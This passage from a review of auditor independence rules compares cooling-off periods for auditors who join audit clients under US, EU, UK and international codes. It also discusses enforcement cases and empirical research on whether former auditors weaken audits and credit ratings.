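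The code defines key audit partners more broadly than the EU does. It includes the partner who reviews the quality of the audit and any other audit partner who makes key decisions on it. Under Article 22a, these partners would wait a year at most, unless they also had primary responsibility for the audit or signed the report. But the code sets no fixed wait for managers and junior staff, however much of the audit they did.

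Section 524 has a separate test for the firm's former senior or managing partner. If that person takes one of the restricted jobs at a public-interest client, the firm is no longer independent unless twelve months have passed since he or she led it. This applies even if he or she never worked on the client's audit. The audit team may well be reluctant to challenge someone who recently ran the firm and had power over their careers. Neither the American waiting period nor Article 22a covers a senior or managing partner who took no part in the audit. Twelve months may be rather short, since most of the partners whom the former leader promoted will still be at the firm.

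Both tests have an exception for mergers, provided the person did not take the job with the merger in mind. The firm must also have settled what it owes the person, except for fixed sums that are immaterial to the firm, and must discuss the position with the client's board.

If neither test applies, for instance because the client is not a public-interest entity, the firm must still cut its significant connections with a former partner or team member who takes an influential job at the client. It then considers whether familiarity or intimidation remains a threat. If so, it might change the audit plan or assign more experienced people to the team.

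Section 522 of the international code covers people who move from a client to its auditor. Anyone who was a director or officer of the client, or an employee with significant influence over its accounts, during the period the audit report covers may not join the audit team. For earlier service, the firm assesses the risk case by case. The EU rule on such moves is broader and excludes anyone whose employment at the client during that period might cause, or be generally perceived as causing, a conflict of interest.

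As with the SEC's rule, neither of these rules imposes a fixed wait once the accounts covering the person's time at the client are finished. But an auditor who spent ten years working for the client's finance chief might find it as hard to be sceptical of the finance chief as an auditor who used to work with that person at the audit firm.

### Penalizing the person or the firm

Under a personal ban like Article 22a, a company cannot make an early hire lawful by replacing its auditor. This is the ban's main advantage over a rule that applies only to the audit firm, at least if the worry is that auditors will be lenient in return for a job, because the person who might be tempted also faces the penalty.

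Setting a large enough penalty is difficult. Finland's maximum fine for breaking the waiting period was €50,000. A finance director's job at a listed company may well be worth much more than that, and the company could offer higher pay to make up for the fine. The preamble to the 2014 amendment suggests that regulators should be able to fine individuals €1 million or more, and that fines should reflect the person's finances. Regulators can also withdraw an auditor's licence, but this is a weak deterrent for someone who is leaving the profession.

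A fine does not remove the former auditor from the client either. If the old firm keeps the audit, its team may have to question a former boss, and Article 22a does not require the firm to resign. Article 22 has a more general rule that forbids a firm to audit a company if a reasonable and informed outsider would conclude that the firm's independence was compromised. That rule could force the firm to resign, but the firm itself is the first to judge whether it applies.

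A penalty on the firm, as in the United States, deals with this problem directly, but people who did nothing wrong bear part of the cost. The firm loses a client, and the company's shareholders have to pay for a new auditor who does not yet know the business. A personal ban avoids that disruption but restricts the auditor's choice of jobs even when the old firm no longer audits the company.

The British combination seems the most complete, because the personal ban discourages auditors from favouring a client they hope to join, and the firm's duty to resign prevents it from deferring to a former colleague afterwards. It is also the most expensive when something goes wrong. Elsewhere, the choice between the two rules depends on whether favours or deference is the greater danger.

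| Rules | Who is bound | Which jobs | How long | When the clock starts | Who bears the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Lead and reviewing partners; others with over ten hours on the audit | Financial reporting oversight roles, including directors | One full annual audit, usually one to two years | When the person last works on the audit | The firm, which cannot audit the company |
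| European Union | Key audit partners; other licensed auditors who worked on the audit | Key management, audit committee, non-executive or supervisory board | Two years for key audit partners at public-interest entities; otherwise one | When the person stops acting on the audit | The auditor |
| United Kingdom | Key audit partners; the firm, if a recent engagement partner moves | Key management, audit committee, any director's post | Two years at public-interest entities, one elsewhere; two for the firm's duty to resign | When the person gives up the role | The auditor, and the firm, which must resign |
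| International code | Key audit partners and the firm's former chief, at public-interest entities | Director, officer, or a post with significant influence over the accounts | Until new accounts covering twelve months are out; twelve months for the chief | When the person gives up the role | The firm, which is no longer independent |

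## What happens before the auditor leaves

A waiting period can deter an auditor from favouring a future employer only by making the job later and less certain, so its effect depends on the job. Suppose an audit manager earns $200,000 a year and a client would pay her $300,000 as finance chief. If the client holds the post open for a year, she can keep working for the audit firm's other clients, so waiting costs her only $100,000. That is a weak deterrent, since it is a tenth of what she would gain over ten years. But few companies would leave their top finance job empty for a year or two, so she would probably lose the post to somebody else.

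The wait should therefore deter an auditor who has a particular vacancy in mind more than one whom the client has promised a job at some later date. In the EU, such promises are harder to secure because the ruling in Case C-950/19 bars the auditor from signing a contract until the wait is over.

An auditor who discusses a job with a client must report the talks and step off the audit, and the firm reviews the auditor's recent work. These measures directly affect the audit.

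### Reporting, removal and review

In the United States, the PCAOB's ET 101-2 requires members of the engagement team to tell their firm promptly if they intend to seek or discuss a job at the client, or if the client offers them one. They must also stay off the audit until they have turned the offer down or stopped pursuing the job. The same applies to anyone else at the firm who could influence the audit. If the person doesn't report or stays on the audit, the firm is no longer independent of that client. The firm must also consider whether to check the person's earlier work or redo some of it.

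The SEC has its own version for firms that audit or review more than 500 SEC-registered companies a year, which only the largest do. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), these firms need written policies that require partners and others connected with an audit to report any job negotiations with the client. The firm must then immediately remove the person from the audit and promptly review all their work on it. This is stricter than the PCAOB's rule, which leaves the extent of the review to the firm, but it applies only once negotiations have started. The policies are also a condition of a wider protection that lets a firm keep its independence when one of its people unknowingly breaks the rules.

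The SEC also restricts the audit firm's own part in hiring. An audit firm may not search for candidates for a client's management jobs, negotiate their pay on the client's behalf or recommend a particular person for a particular job. If the client asks, it may interview candidates for accounting posts and give an opinion on their competence. These limits partly match the Cohen Commission's 1978 proposal to stop firms from helping their staff find jobs with clients. In a 1990 study that Geiger and colleagues cite, bank loan officers agreed with that proposal, while partners in large audit firms opposed it.

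In the UK, a partner who decides to join a client must tell the firm at once and come off the audit. As a general principle, the FRC's *Revised Ethical Standard 2019* allows a firm to deal with a threat to independence that comes from an individual by excluding that person from any role with influence over the audit. If that would not satisfy a reasonable and informed outsider, the firm must take further steps or withdraw.

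A British firm can still give its opinion after an inadvertent breach if it has proper reporting procedures and acts promptly, for example by having another partner review the person's work. Under the consultation text in the FRC's *Revised Ethical Standard Key Changes* (2023), a deliberate breach can never count as inadvertent, so a firm could not easily use this provision to excuse an auditor who knowingly hid job talks.

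The international code treats job negotiations as a self-interest threat, meaning a risk that the prospect of personal gain will influence the auditor. South Africa's code for auditors, issued under the *Auditing Profession Act, 2005*, has the same provision. Firms must require members of the audit team to report when they enter negotiations with a client. The firm then judges how serious the threat is and may remove the person from the team or have someone review the person's significant judgements. In the United States, the firm must remove the person.

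Even the PCAOB's early trigger can come too late, because an auditor may hope for a job at a client for years before intending to do anything about it. No rule can sensibly require people to report a vague hope, so only the review of past work addresses that period. A reviewer can see whether the auditor carried out the planned tests and whether the evidence supports the conclusions, but will find it much harder to spot a question the auditor should have asked and didn't.

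### Whether anyone reports

These safeguards work only if the firm is told about an auditor's job talks with a client. Auditors who report such talks have to stop working on that client's audit for the time being and reveal that they are thinking of leaving, even if no offer follows. The PCAOB's inspectors have found that some auditors don't report them. Geiger and colleagues mention a senior audit manager at PricewaterhouseCoopers who sought to become finance chief at MicroStrategy, an American software company, while still working on its audit.

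Colleagues may know that an auditor is considering a job with a client, and the PCAOB expects them to report it. Kaplan and Whitecotton (2001), in *An examination of auditors' reporting intentions*, tested whether they would. They gave audit seniors, who rank below managers, a case in which a manager was considering a job with a client and had not withdrawn from its audit, as the AICPA's ethics ruling required. The seniors were generally unlikely to report the manager. They were more willing if they expected reporting to do them little personal harm, or if they felt responsible for reporting.

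The experiment asked people what they would do in an imaginary case, and they may be less willing to speak up when a real manager decides their next promotion. The findings still suggest that a firm could let junior staff report in confidence and make clear that reporting is part of their job. It could also ask everyone on the team, at the start and end of each audit, whether they have discussed a job with the client. Anyone hiding such a discussion would then at least have to make a false statement.

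### Lending an auditor to the client

Auditors sometimes work for a client temporarily, on secondment. No waiting period applies because they never leave their audit firm. The FRC's *Final Decision Notice* on the 2014 audit of Conviviality Retail, a British drinks retailer, shows how a secondment can go wrong.

Conviviality listed its shares in July 2013. In February 2014 its finance director asked Grant Thornton, the company's auditor, to help prepare its first annual accounts as a listed company. Kevin Engel, the partner in charge of the audit, offered to lend the company a senior manager who had been due to run the audit day to day. Under the rules at the time, auditors could give a listed client this kind of help only in an emergency, and only using staff with no involvement in the audit.

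Engel told the firm's ethics team that the manager had not worked with the client. But earlier that month the manager had drafted the audit plan at his request and recorded four and a half hours for it. Her draft identified the main risks in the accounts and how much testing each needed. The ethics team approved the secondment as an emergency, on condition that she did only mechanical work, that someone more senior reviewed it, and that she stayed off the audit for at least a year afterwards. She then worked at Conviviality for about 18 days between late April and July, helping with accounts that her colleagues were auditing.

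The FRC found that there was no emergency. The company had more than eight months between its first request and the legal deadline for its accounts, and any competent accountant could have done the work. The FRC also found that Engel had acted without integrity, because he told the manager to move her hours off the audit's time code to conceal her part in it. In his interview he gave a second reason, that the hours would have worsened the audit's ratio of fees to time spent, but he accepted that an outsider who saw them would have asked questions. He admitted the breaches, and in 2020 the FRC gave him a severe reprimand and banned him permanently from signing audit reports. It made no findings against the manager or anyone else.

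Nothing in the decision suggests that the manager wanted a permanent job at Conviviality. The firm had more to gain from pleasing the client, since it expected £187,550 in fees for other services, including £15,000 for the secondment, compared with £40,000 for the audit. But the secondment carried two of the dangers of a permanent move. Someone who knew where the auditors would look was helping to prepare the accounts, and people who worked with her had to check them. The safeguards also failed because the ethics team relied on what the partner chose to tell it, and a duty to report job talks can fail in the same way.

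The American cooling-off rule would not have made the manager wait, because she recorded only four and a half hours and the threshold is ten. But a different American rule would have prohibited the secondment. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an auditor is not independent if it acts "temporarily or permanently" as an employee of an audit client. The international code (IESBA, 2025) forbids a firm to provide a public-interest entity with any service whose results the firm might have to evaluate in its audit, whatever safeguards are in place.

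### Do job prospects weaken audits?

Ege, Kim and Wang (2024), in *Auditor distraction*, examined whether audits get worse when auditors have more jobs to choose from. They counted job advertisements that asked for public accounting experience, excluding those from accounting firms, in each American metropolitan area with audit offices. The counts covered the first quarter of each year from 2010 to 2019, the busy season when auditors finish most of their work on annual accounts. The counts varied a lot. In the New York area, for example, they fell by 30.4% between 2017 and 2018 and then rose by 48.6% the next year, according to George Mason University (2024), where Kim teaches.

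Audits in areas with more advertisements were more likely to miss errors. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the data, made a later restatement 3.6–4.3% more likely. If these percentages are relative increases, the effect is modest. For example, a rate of 100 restatements per 1,000 sets of accounts would rise to about 104.

Ege and colleagues attribute the effect to distraction. Auditors who are applying for jobs, talking to recruiters or thinking about leaving pay less attention to the audit, and those who do leave must be replaced. The link was stronger in offices with heavy workloads and when the advertisements came from companies without publicly traded shares, which probably offer an easier working life. It was weaker where firms had given large pay rises before the busy season.

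Leniency does not easily explain that last result, because an auditor has no obvious reason to go easy on a listed client to impress a nearby private company. The study measured job openings across an area, not talks between an auditor and a client, so it does not rule out that auditors favour clients they hope to join. But it does show that job prospects can harm an audit without any favouritism. A cooling-off period would do little about this, since most employers in an area are not the auditor's clients. Better pay and lighter workloads might help more, although Kim notes that the largest firms motivate junior staff partly with the promise of a big salary increase when they leave.

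Geiger and colleagues provide a more direct test of leniency. They compared 116 companies that hired a senior finance executive straight from their audit firm between 1989 and 1999 with 116 similar companies that hired from outside auditing, and with 73 companies that hired from a different audit firm. If the future executives had been lenient while they were still auditors, abnormal accruals might have been unusually large in the year before the move. But the gap between the companies that hired their own auditors and the other groups appeared in the year of the hire. This is only weak evidence against widespread leniency beforehand, because the sample is small and abnormal accruals are a rough measure that would miss many kinds of favour.

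### Evidence from credit ratings

Leniency is easier to detect in credit ratings than in audits, because ratings are published and several agencies often rate the same company. A rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and individual analysts help to set it. Some analysts leave to work for companies they have rated. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, American agencies have had to disclose such moves and review the analyst's earlier ratings, much as an audit firm reviews the work of someone who is leaving for a client.

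Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, compared these analysts' ratings of their future employers with those from benchmark agencies, whose analysts were not about to join the company. They measured how the gap changed as the move approached. If both agencies had rated a company BBB, and the departing analyst's agency then raised it to A while the other did not, the difference would count as inflation, because the benchmark agency should also have raised its rating if the company's finances had really improved.

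They found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before changing jobs, but found no evidence that the same analysts inflated the ratings of other companies, so the analysts had not become more generous in general. Market measures of the future employers' credit quality also indicated that the inflated ratings had become less informative. The ratings should have been especially informative if the analysts had joined companies that they rightly thought were better than other people realized. Favouritism towards a future employer therefore fits these results better than superior knowledge does.

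### Getting hired by being good at the job

The prospect of a job could also make people stricter. An employer that wants expertise will prefer someone who has shown it, so an ambitious auditor or analyst has a reason to work hard and find mistakes. Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, tested this with 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's, who between 2000 and 2009 rated 24,406 securities backed by pools of loans. Of the analysts, 27% later joined a prestigious investment bank that arranged deals rated by Moody's, and 13% joined one whose deals they had rated themselves.

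Kempf judged accuracy mainly by how far Moody's later corrected an analyst's first rating. A separate team made the corrections, so analysts could not protect their own records. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products at the same time were 78%, or 5.5 percentage points, more likely to be hired by one of these banks.

Because banks might have picked analysts who were already good, Kempf tested whether the prospect of a job made analysts better by following the same analysts as outside events changed their chances of being hired. These events were a sudden change in the banks' demand for staff and the departure of analysts who had started in the same year but rated different kinds of securities. By both methods, a one-standard-deviation rise in the chance of being hired appeared to improve accuracy by 38–44%.

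But the analysts were no more accurate than their colleagues on deals arranged by their future employers. Their accuracy on those deals began to worsen in their last year at Moody's, according to the economics website ProMarket. Kempf also found that optimistic ratings did not improve an analyst's chances of being hired in general, but rating a particular bank's deal optimistically made that bank more likely to hire the analyst.

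These findings are compatible with those of Cornaggia and colleagues. The general hope of a better job seems to encourage good work, but the prospect of a job at a company under review seems to encourage favours. Kempf concluded that banning analysts only from joining companies they had recently rated would do less to weaken their incentive to work hard than a broad ban would. The cooling-off rules for auditors are similarly narrow, since they mostly restrict moves to the auditor's own former clients.

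Auditors probably have less to gain from being strict than these analysts did. Anyone can check later whether a rating was right, but an audit opinion is a team's work, and outsiders cannot tell who found the errors. The client's managers see an individual auditor's work most closely, and they might also benefit from leniency. Most of the auditors in Imhoff's survey who went to a client joined one they had audited, so they were often seeking work from people who had watched them work. Some of those employers will have wanted a finance chief who could find mistakes. Studies of SEC lawyers who later join private law firms have tested the same two incentives.

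## Former auditors as executives: accounts, audit opinions and the choice of auditor

After an auditor becomes an executive at a client, signs of a weaker audit may appear in two public records. The accounts may contain adjustments that a tougher auditor would have stopped, and the audit opinion may be clean when the company deserved a warning. Neither record shows what the engagement team did, so researchers look for average differences across many companies with and without executives who came from the audit firm.

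### The Jones model

A company that delivers goods in December and gets the cash in February counts the sale in December's profit. Accruals are the adjustments that account for the difference between profit and cash flow. Many depend on estimates, such as how many customers will never pay, so managers can use them to raise or lower profit without changing cash flow. But every company has accruals, and most are legitimate, so researchers need to estimate how large they would normally be.

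Most use some version of a model that Jennifer Jones published in 1991, in a study of companies under American import relief investigations, which had a reason to make their profits look weak. In their 2002 draft, Geiger and colleagues used this version for total accruals:

T / A = a × (1 / A) + b × (ΔS − ΔR) / A + c × (P / A) + e

T is the company's total accruals in the year, and A is its total assets at the start of the year. ΔS is the change in its sales, ΔR is the change in its receivables (what customers owe it), and P is the original cost of its buildings and equipment. Dividing by A makes large and small companies comparable.

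The researchers use regression to find the values of a, b and c that best fit the companies in one industry. b should be positive, because a growing company tends to build up stock, and c should be negative, because buildings and equipment depreciate, which reduces profit but not cash. The formula leaves out sales growth that customers have not yet paid for, because booking credit sales too early is an easy way to inflate profit. Researchers treat the remainder, e, which the formula does not predict, as the company's abnormal accruals.

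Suppose a manufacturer starts the year with assets of $1,000 million, including plant that cost $500 million. During the year its sales grow by $100 million and its receivables by $20 million. Its current assets other than cash grow by $70 million, its current liabilities other than debt grow by $20 million, and it charges $40 million of depreciation. Total accruals are 70 − 20 − 40 = $10 million, or 1% of assets. If the industry's figures give a = 2 (in millions of dollars), b = 0.1 and c = −0.08, the formula predicts accruals of 0.002 + 0.008 − 0.040 = −0.03, or −3% of assets. Abnormal accruals are the difference, 4% of assets, so profit is $40 million higher than the formula would predict from the company's cash flow.

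The managers may have inflated the profit by $40 million, or they may have built up stock for a new product, which the formula does not take into account. A figure of 4% is not unusual. At the companies in the 2002 draft that hired a finance executive who had not come from auditing, the average size of abnormal accruals in the year of the hire was 8.7% of assets, whether they raised or lowered profit. The published accounts also show only the figures that remained after the audit. If the managers first tried to add $60 million and the auditors made them take out $20 million, the model would give the same result as if the auditors had accepted a $40 million adjustment without question.

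For these reasons the model cannot show whether a particular audit was good or bad. It is more useful for comparing averages between companies with and without former auditors as executives, because the innocent explanations should affect both groups about equally. That assumption fails if, for example, the companies that hire former auditors are also growing faster or reorganizing.

Researchers often ignore the sign of abnormal accruals, since managers may want to lower profit in a good year to keep some in reserve for a bad one. But a new finance chief who writes off old errors also produces large abnormal accruals. Someone who has just audited the company may know better than anyone where those errors are, so their honest clean-up could look like manipulation.

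### Conflicting results on accruals

*Former audit partners and abnormal accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) applied the Jones model to company accounts for 1998 and 1999. Companies that employed a former partner of their current auditor as an officer or director had larger abnormal accruals than other companies, even after the study controlled for other likely causes. These accruals were larger in absolute size and also tended to increase profit. Because the Jones model can mislead when a company has a very good or very bad year, Menon and Williams also compared companies with similar performance and got consistent results.

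They also found that more of the companies with former partners just met analysts' profit forecasts than one would expect, and fewer just missed them. A company about to fall one cent per share short has a strong reason to find the extra cent, and a lenient auditor may let it. This finding matters because it does not depend on the Jones model, though a former partner might also be good at steering analysts towards a forecast the company can meet.

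Krishnan and Dowdell (2004) focused on finance chiefs in *Former Audit Firm Personnel as CFOs*, which Daugherty and Dickins list among the studies that connected former auditors with earnings management. The strength of the connection depended on whether the finance chief had been a partner or an employee at the audit firm, and on how long after leaving the firm they had joined the company. If the connection weakens with time, that would support a waiting period, but its variation with rank would count against making everybody wait equally long. Daugherty and Dickins used the study to question the uniform one-year wait in the United States.

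Geiger and colleagues drew opposite conclusions from their data at different times, which makes their evidence harder to interpret. In December 2002, a month before the SEC adopted its rule, Marshall Geiger sent the agency a draft and wrote that the draft's findings supported the restriction. The draft covers hires by companies on two American stock exchanges, excluding banks and utilities. Everyone hired from an audit firm had been a manager or partner there, and those in the main group moved directly from the firm to its client. The figures below are the average size of total abnormal accruals, ignoring the sign, as a percentage of assets.

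| Where the new finance executive came from | Year before the hire | Year of the hire | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own audit firm (116 companies) | 11.2% | 11.0% | 9.1% |
| Outside auditing (116 companies) | 10.4% | 8.7% | 8.8% |
| A different audit firm (73 companies) | 10.9% | 7.6% | 7.7% |

In the year of the hire, the companies that recruited from their own auditor were 2.3 percentage points above the first comparison group and 3.4 points above the second. For a company with $195 million of assets, which was typical of the sample, 2.3 points is about $4.5 million. The three groups did not differ significantly in the year before or after the hire.

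In the version published in 2005, Geiger and colleagues concluded that earnings management was "no greater immediately before or after hiring" than in three comparison groups, including a newly added group of companies that kept their existing finance executives. They now said their results generally did not support regulators' concerns.

The draft's figures suggest one reason for the reversal. Abnormal accruals at the companies that hired their auditors hardly changed, from 11.2% in the year before the hire to 11.0% in the year of the hire. The gap opened because accruals fell at the other companies. The published version used changes in accruals, and on that measure these averages show no sign that the arrival of a former auditor made the accounts worse. One could still argue that a new finance executive normally brings accruals down and that a former auditor fails to do so, but this is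 a much weaker charge than the draft's.

The draft had other warning signs. When positive and negative values were allowed to offset each other, the average abnormal accrual of the companies that hired their auditors was almost zero, and 51% of the values were positive, so these companies were not inflating their profits overall. Their sales had also grown faster in the year of the hire, by an average of 35% of assets compared with 24% at the matched companies. The draft did not count this difference as significant, because it would arise by chance about 7% of the time, but fast growth makes the Jones model less reliable. When all three groups were compared at once, with a correction for multiple comparisons, the gap in total accruals with the matched companies was no longer significant. The gap in current accruals, which managers can adjust more easily in the short run, was still significant,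 but only barely.

The published result deserves more weight than the draft's, but it does not prove that former auditors are harmless. Accruals varied so much from company to company that a test on groups as small as the draft's would usually have missed a true gap of one percentage point.

### Why the studies disagree

Menon and Williams studied only former partners who were executives or directors at the company in 1998 or 1999. Geiger and colleagues studied finance executives who had just moved, many of whom had been managers at the audit firm. Menon and Williams's subjects were therefore more senior, and some had probably left the firm many years earlier. If both studies are right, the alumni effect comes mainly from senior people and lasts a long time, so a one-year wait would do little to reduce it. Such a wait would also have done little about the Andersen alumni at Waste Management.

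The period seems to matter less. Menon and Williams chose to study the end of a stock market boom, when companies were under pressure to show growing profits, but Geiger and colleagues, in their draft, found no significant trend over the 1990s. Abnormal accruals in the year of the hire averaged 10.4% of assets for people hired from 1989 to 1994 and 11.4% for those hired later.

More importantly, the studies made different comparisons. Menon and Williams compared companies that employed former partners with companies that did not, but those that did may have had unusual accruals even before the hire. Research on how long a company keeps the same audit firm has a similar weakness. Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024) point out in *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research* that most studies have compared different auditor-client relationships, although the question is how audit quality changes over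 time within one. Geiger and colleagues followed the same companies before and after a hire, which removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, but not the effect of whatever led a company to look for a new finance executive that year.

Selection could bias the results in either direction. A company with messy accounts has more reason to hire someone who already understands them, which would make former auditors look worse than they are. But an auditor who knows a client's accounts well can avoid joining a client that is in trouble, which would make former auditors look better than they are.

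The effect of a finance chief's tie to a former audit firm is also hard to separate from the effect of audit training. Finance chiefs who used to be auditors differ from other finance chiefs even when their former firm doesn't audit the company. *The effect of prior audit experience on CFO financial reporting aggressiveness* (Condie, Obermire and colleagues, 2021) compared finance chiefs who had been audit managers or partners with those who had not, regardless of which firm they had worked for. Those with audit experience reported less aggressively on average, which fits the idea that auditors stay cautious after moving to a company, but they became more aggressive over time.

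This complicates the case for a waiting period, which assumes that former auditors become safer with time. Their caution may fade along with their friendships at the firm and their knowledge of its audit plan. The existing rules mostly avoid this problem because they let an auditor spend the wait auditing other clients, but a rule requiring a year away from all auditing would not. Condie and colleagues also found that audit fees were lower for companies with these finance chiefs and rose with their time away from auditing, so auditors seem to expect the same pattern.

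However, Krishnan, Su and Visvanathan found in *Does accounting and financial expertise in the c-suite aid or mitigate earnings management?* that chief executives and finance chiefs with accounting and financial expertise appeared to manage earnings more aggressively at large American companies in the S&P 500. Their definition of expertise is broader than audit experience, so the two findings can both be true. Someone who has spent years preparing accounts knows how to adjust them but may never have learned an auditor's caution.

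CPA Practice Advisor (2018) reported on a study of 3,252 public companies over ten years. The researchers looked at former audit partners and managers in top jobs, together with how far executives' pay exceeded a predicted level. In an average year, about 12% of the companies had at least one such former auditor, most often as finance chief. About 10% of all the companies' financial reports contained misstatements that they later corrected. The researchers found an increased risk of misstatement that audit fees did not reflect, and suggested that auditors were focusing on the advantages of a competent executive. That focus would be a problem even if the executive had never worked for the firm doing the audit.

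Companies that hired from a different audit firm are therefore an especially useful comparison for those that hired from their own auditor, because both groups got a trained auditor. In the 2002 draft, the gap was wider with this comparison group than with companies that hired from outside auditing, as one would expect if the tie mattered and audit training made people more careful. But this group was the smallest, and the researchers did not match its companies to the others.

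The audit might also suffer simply because the team has lost someone. According to the University at Buffalo (2025), researchers who used online job profiles of staff at 20 major American accounting firms from 2010 to 2017 found that losing staff reduced audit quality and led more clients to change auditors. When a manager who knows a client well leaves to become its finance chief, the remaining team has to audit the client without her expertise, so the accounts could get worse even if nobody on the team deferred to her. A cooling-off period would not help with this and might make it slightly worse, because someone who moves to other clients at the same firm to begin the period leaves the engagement team earlier.

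### Clean opinions

Audit opinions offer a test that does not depend on accruals. Lennox (2005), in *Audit quality and executive officers' affiliations with CPA firms*, called executives affiliated if they had worked for the firm that now audited their company. Of these affiliations, 71.3% were employment affiliations, in which an auditor took a job at an audit client. The rest were alma mater affiliations, in which a company hired an audit firm where one of its executives had worked.

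Affiliated companies, with either type of tie, were significantly more likely than others to receive clean opinions. This could be because audit firms go easy on former colleagues, or because auditors know which clients are sound and take jobs only at those. The second, innocent explanation works well for employment affiliations but less well for the other type, where the executive worked at the company before the firm audited it. Even there, healthy companies could be more likely to become affiliated, because an audit firm can turn down a company that looks likely to fail and an executive may help persuade it that a company is healthy.

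Lennox also found that affiliated executives were significantly less likely than unaffiliated ones to leave after a clean opinion. He suggested that companies value the tie more once they have received a clean opinion. If so, companies think the tie helps them, although they might have proper reasons to value a finance chief who gets the accounts through an audit smoothly. The finding is hard to explain if companies hire former auditors only for their technical skill, since that skill should be worth keeping whatever the opinion.

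Lennox's results do not directly contradict those of Geiger and colleagues. Auditors form an opinion on the accounts as a whole, and a firm might refuse to let a former colleague inflate a bad-debt estimate but hesitate to warn investors about the company. Lennox also studied alma mater affiliations, which include executives who left the firm at any time, while Geiger and colleagues studied only recent moves. Finley, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Employee Movements from Audit Firms to Audit Clients*, call people who move straight from the audit firm to its client "direct alumni hires". Regulators' waiting periods cover only some of these people, and evidence about alumni in general may be a poor guide to them.

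### When the company hires the executive's old firm

A waiting period does not cover alma mater affiliations. Suppose a manager left an audit firm in 2015 and became a company's finance chief in 2018. If the company appoints her old firm as its auditor in 2026, neither the SEC's one-year rule nor the EU's Article 22a applies, because she never worked on the company's audit. The American limits on money that a firm still owes its former partners could apply, but only if the firm still owed her something.

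Executives seem to bring in their old audit firms. Lennox and Park (2007), in *Audit firm appointments, audit firm alumni, and audit committee independence*, found that companies appointed their officers' former firms more often than they appointed other audit firms. They build on Iyer, Bamber and Barefield (1997), who found that alumni with stronger ties to their old firm were more inclined to send it business. A senior executive can do that by recommending the firm as auditor.

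Lennox and Park also found that companies with more independent audit committees were less likely to appoint an executive's former audit firm. An independent committee should welcome an executive's recommendation if it is based on knowing that the firm does good work, so its reluctance suggests that it sees a risk in the tie, or at least worries about how the appointment would look. Companies with independent committees probably differ in other ways too, some of which may affect their choice of auditor.

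Executives kept some influence over the choice of auditor after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, although the Act should have weakened it by making the audit committees of listed companies directly responsible for the appointment. Dhaliwal and colleagues (2015) found that after the Act managers were still more likely to bring in a firm where they had worked. A committee relies on the finance chief's view of how well different auditors understand the business, and it is hard to see how a rule could prevent the finance chief from having an opinion.

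An executive can also have a personal tie to an audit firm without having worked there. *The Downside of the Network Ties between CEO/CFOs and Auditors* covers chief executives and finance chiefs who sit on another company's board and so get to know that company's auditor. Among companies that changed auditors between 2003 and 2012, those whose executives had such a tie were more likely to choose the connected firm.

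The researchers then used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how two groups change over the same period. If audit quality fell by, say, five points at companies that switched to the connected firm and by two points at companies that switched to an unconnected one, the estimated effect of the connection would be three points. Quality did fall more at companies that chose the connected firm, especially when the executive knew the local office that would do the audit. This is better evidence than a simple comparison because both groups had just changed auditors. But a company that expects trouble with its accounts may choose a familiar auditor for that reason, and the estimate would then include the trouble as an effect of the connection.

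Lennox and Yu (2016) found the reverse in a similar study that also counted outside directors' ties. Companies that hired auditors whom their directors and executives knew through other boards had better audits and kept those auditors longer. The two results may be compatible, because outside directors are supposed to supervise the managers and have more reason to want a strict auditor. The effect of a tie may depend on whether the person who knows the auditor prepares the accounts or has to check them.

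Executives choose auditors long after any cooling-off period would have ended, so other remedies are needed. An independent audit committee seems the most promising. Companies could also tell investors when an executive used to work for the audit firm. According to Geiger and colleagues, the Independence Standards Board's 2000 standard required former auditors to disclose their old employer in the company's proxy statement, which shareholders receive before they vote.

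### Did the 2002 rule make a difference?

Geiger admitted in the letter to the SEC that the study could not test whether the employment restriction would work. The draft ended with a call for research on whether the waiting period deterred such moves, and whether people who had waited a year then did less to manage earnings. More than twenty years later, no published study appears to have isolated the rule's effect on audits.

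A simple comparison of accounts before and after the Act will not answer the question. The accounting professor Thomas Lys and two colleagues found that managers used accruals less to manage earnings after the Act, but that real earnings management increased, according to Kellogg Insight, the research magazine of Northwestern University's business school. Real earnings management means changing the business itself, for instance by cutting research spending to raise this year's profit. Smaller abnormal accruals after 2002 therefore do not prove that managers had become more honest.

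The fall in accrual-based earnings management could also have many causes. Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, and the Act created the PCAOB to inspect audit firms and made chief executives certify their companies' accounts. Almost every listed American company had to follow the new law, so there was no similar group of exempt companies to compare them with. Some companies had also changed their hiring before the rule began. Cendant, a travel and property group, announced in 2002 that it would no longer hire people who worked on its audit.

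The rule also changed who moved. Before 2003, a study could include everyone who went straight from the audit team to the client's finance department. Afterwards, some auditors who would have moved this way stayed where they were, others waited, and a few joined companies that were willing to change auditors. Those who waited may have been more patient or more valuable to the client than those who used to move at once. Any difference between the accounts of companies that hired before and after the rule could come from these differences between the recruits rather than from the year's delay.

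*The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door*, a review of 47 works on the subject, describes how PricewaterhouseCoopers used the rule's exception for emergencies to keep auditing Colonial, an American bank, in 2005 and 2006 after one of the senior managers on the audit had taken a top financial oversight job there. The review quotes Lynn Turner, a former SEC chief accountant, who said the firm should not have relied on the exception. Colonial collapsed in 2009, and the firm later settled a $5.5 billion lawsuit over its failure to detect a fraud involving executives of the bank and of a mortgage lender. The case shows that a firm can invoke the exception for exactly the kind of move the rule was meant to stop, although, as with Enron, a former auditor's presence does not prove that the tie caused the failure.

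Evidence from outside the United States could help, because waiting periods differ between countries. The review lists two years for the United Kingdom, Australia, Malaysia and Germany, and one year for Singapore and Hong Kong. But American studies dominate the research, and most of the 47 works are about what happens after the move, not before it. Their results also conflict. Ahmad (2015) concluded that the hiring of auditors by clients damages the appearance of independence, while Sori and Mohamad (2008) generally found no support for such concerns. A comparison of countries would also have to allow for differences in how strictly they enforce their rules. In one British case, the FRC fined KPMG £162,500 because a partner became a director of Pendragon, a car dealer that the firm audited, only nine months after stepping down. The FRC thought KPMG's procedures for deciding whether to resign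 as auditor were not good enough.

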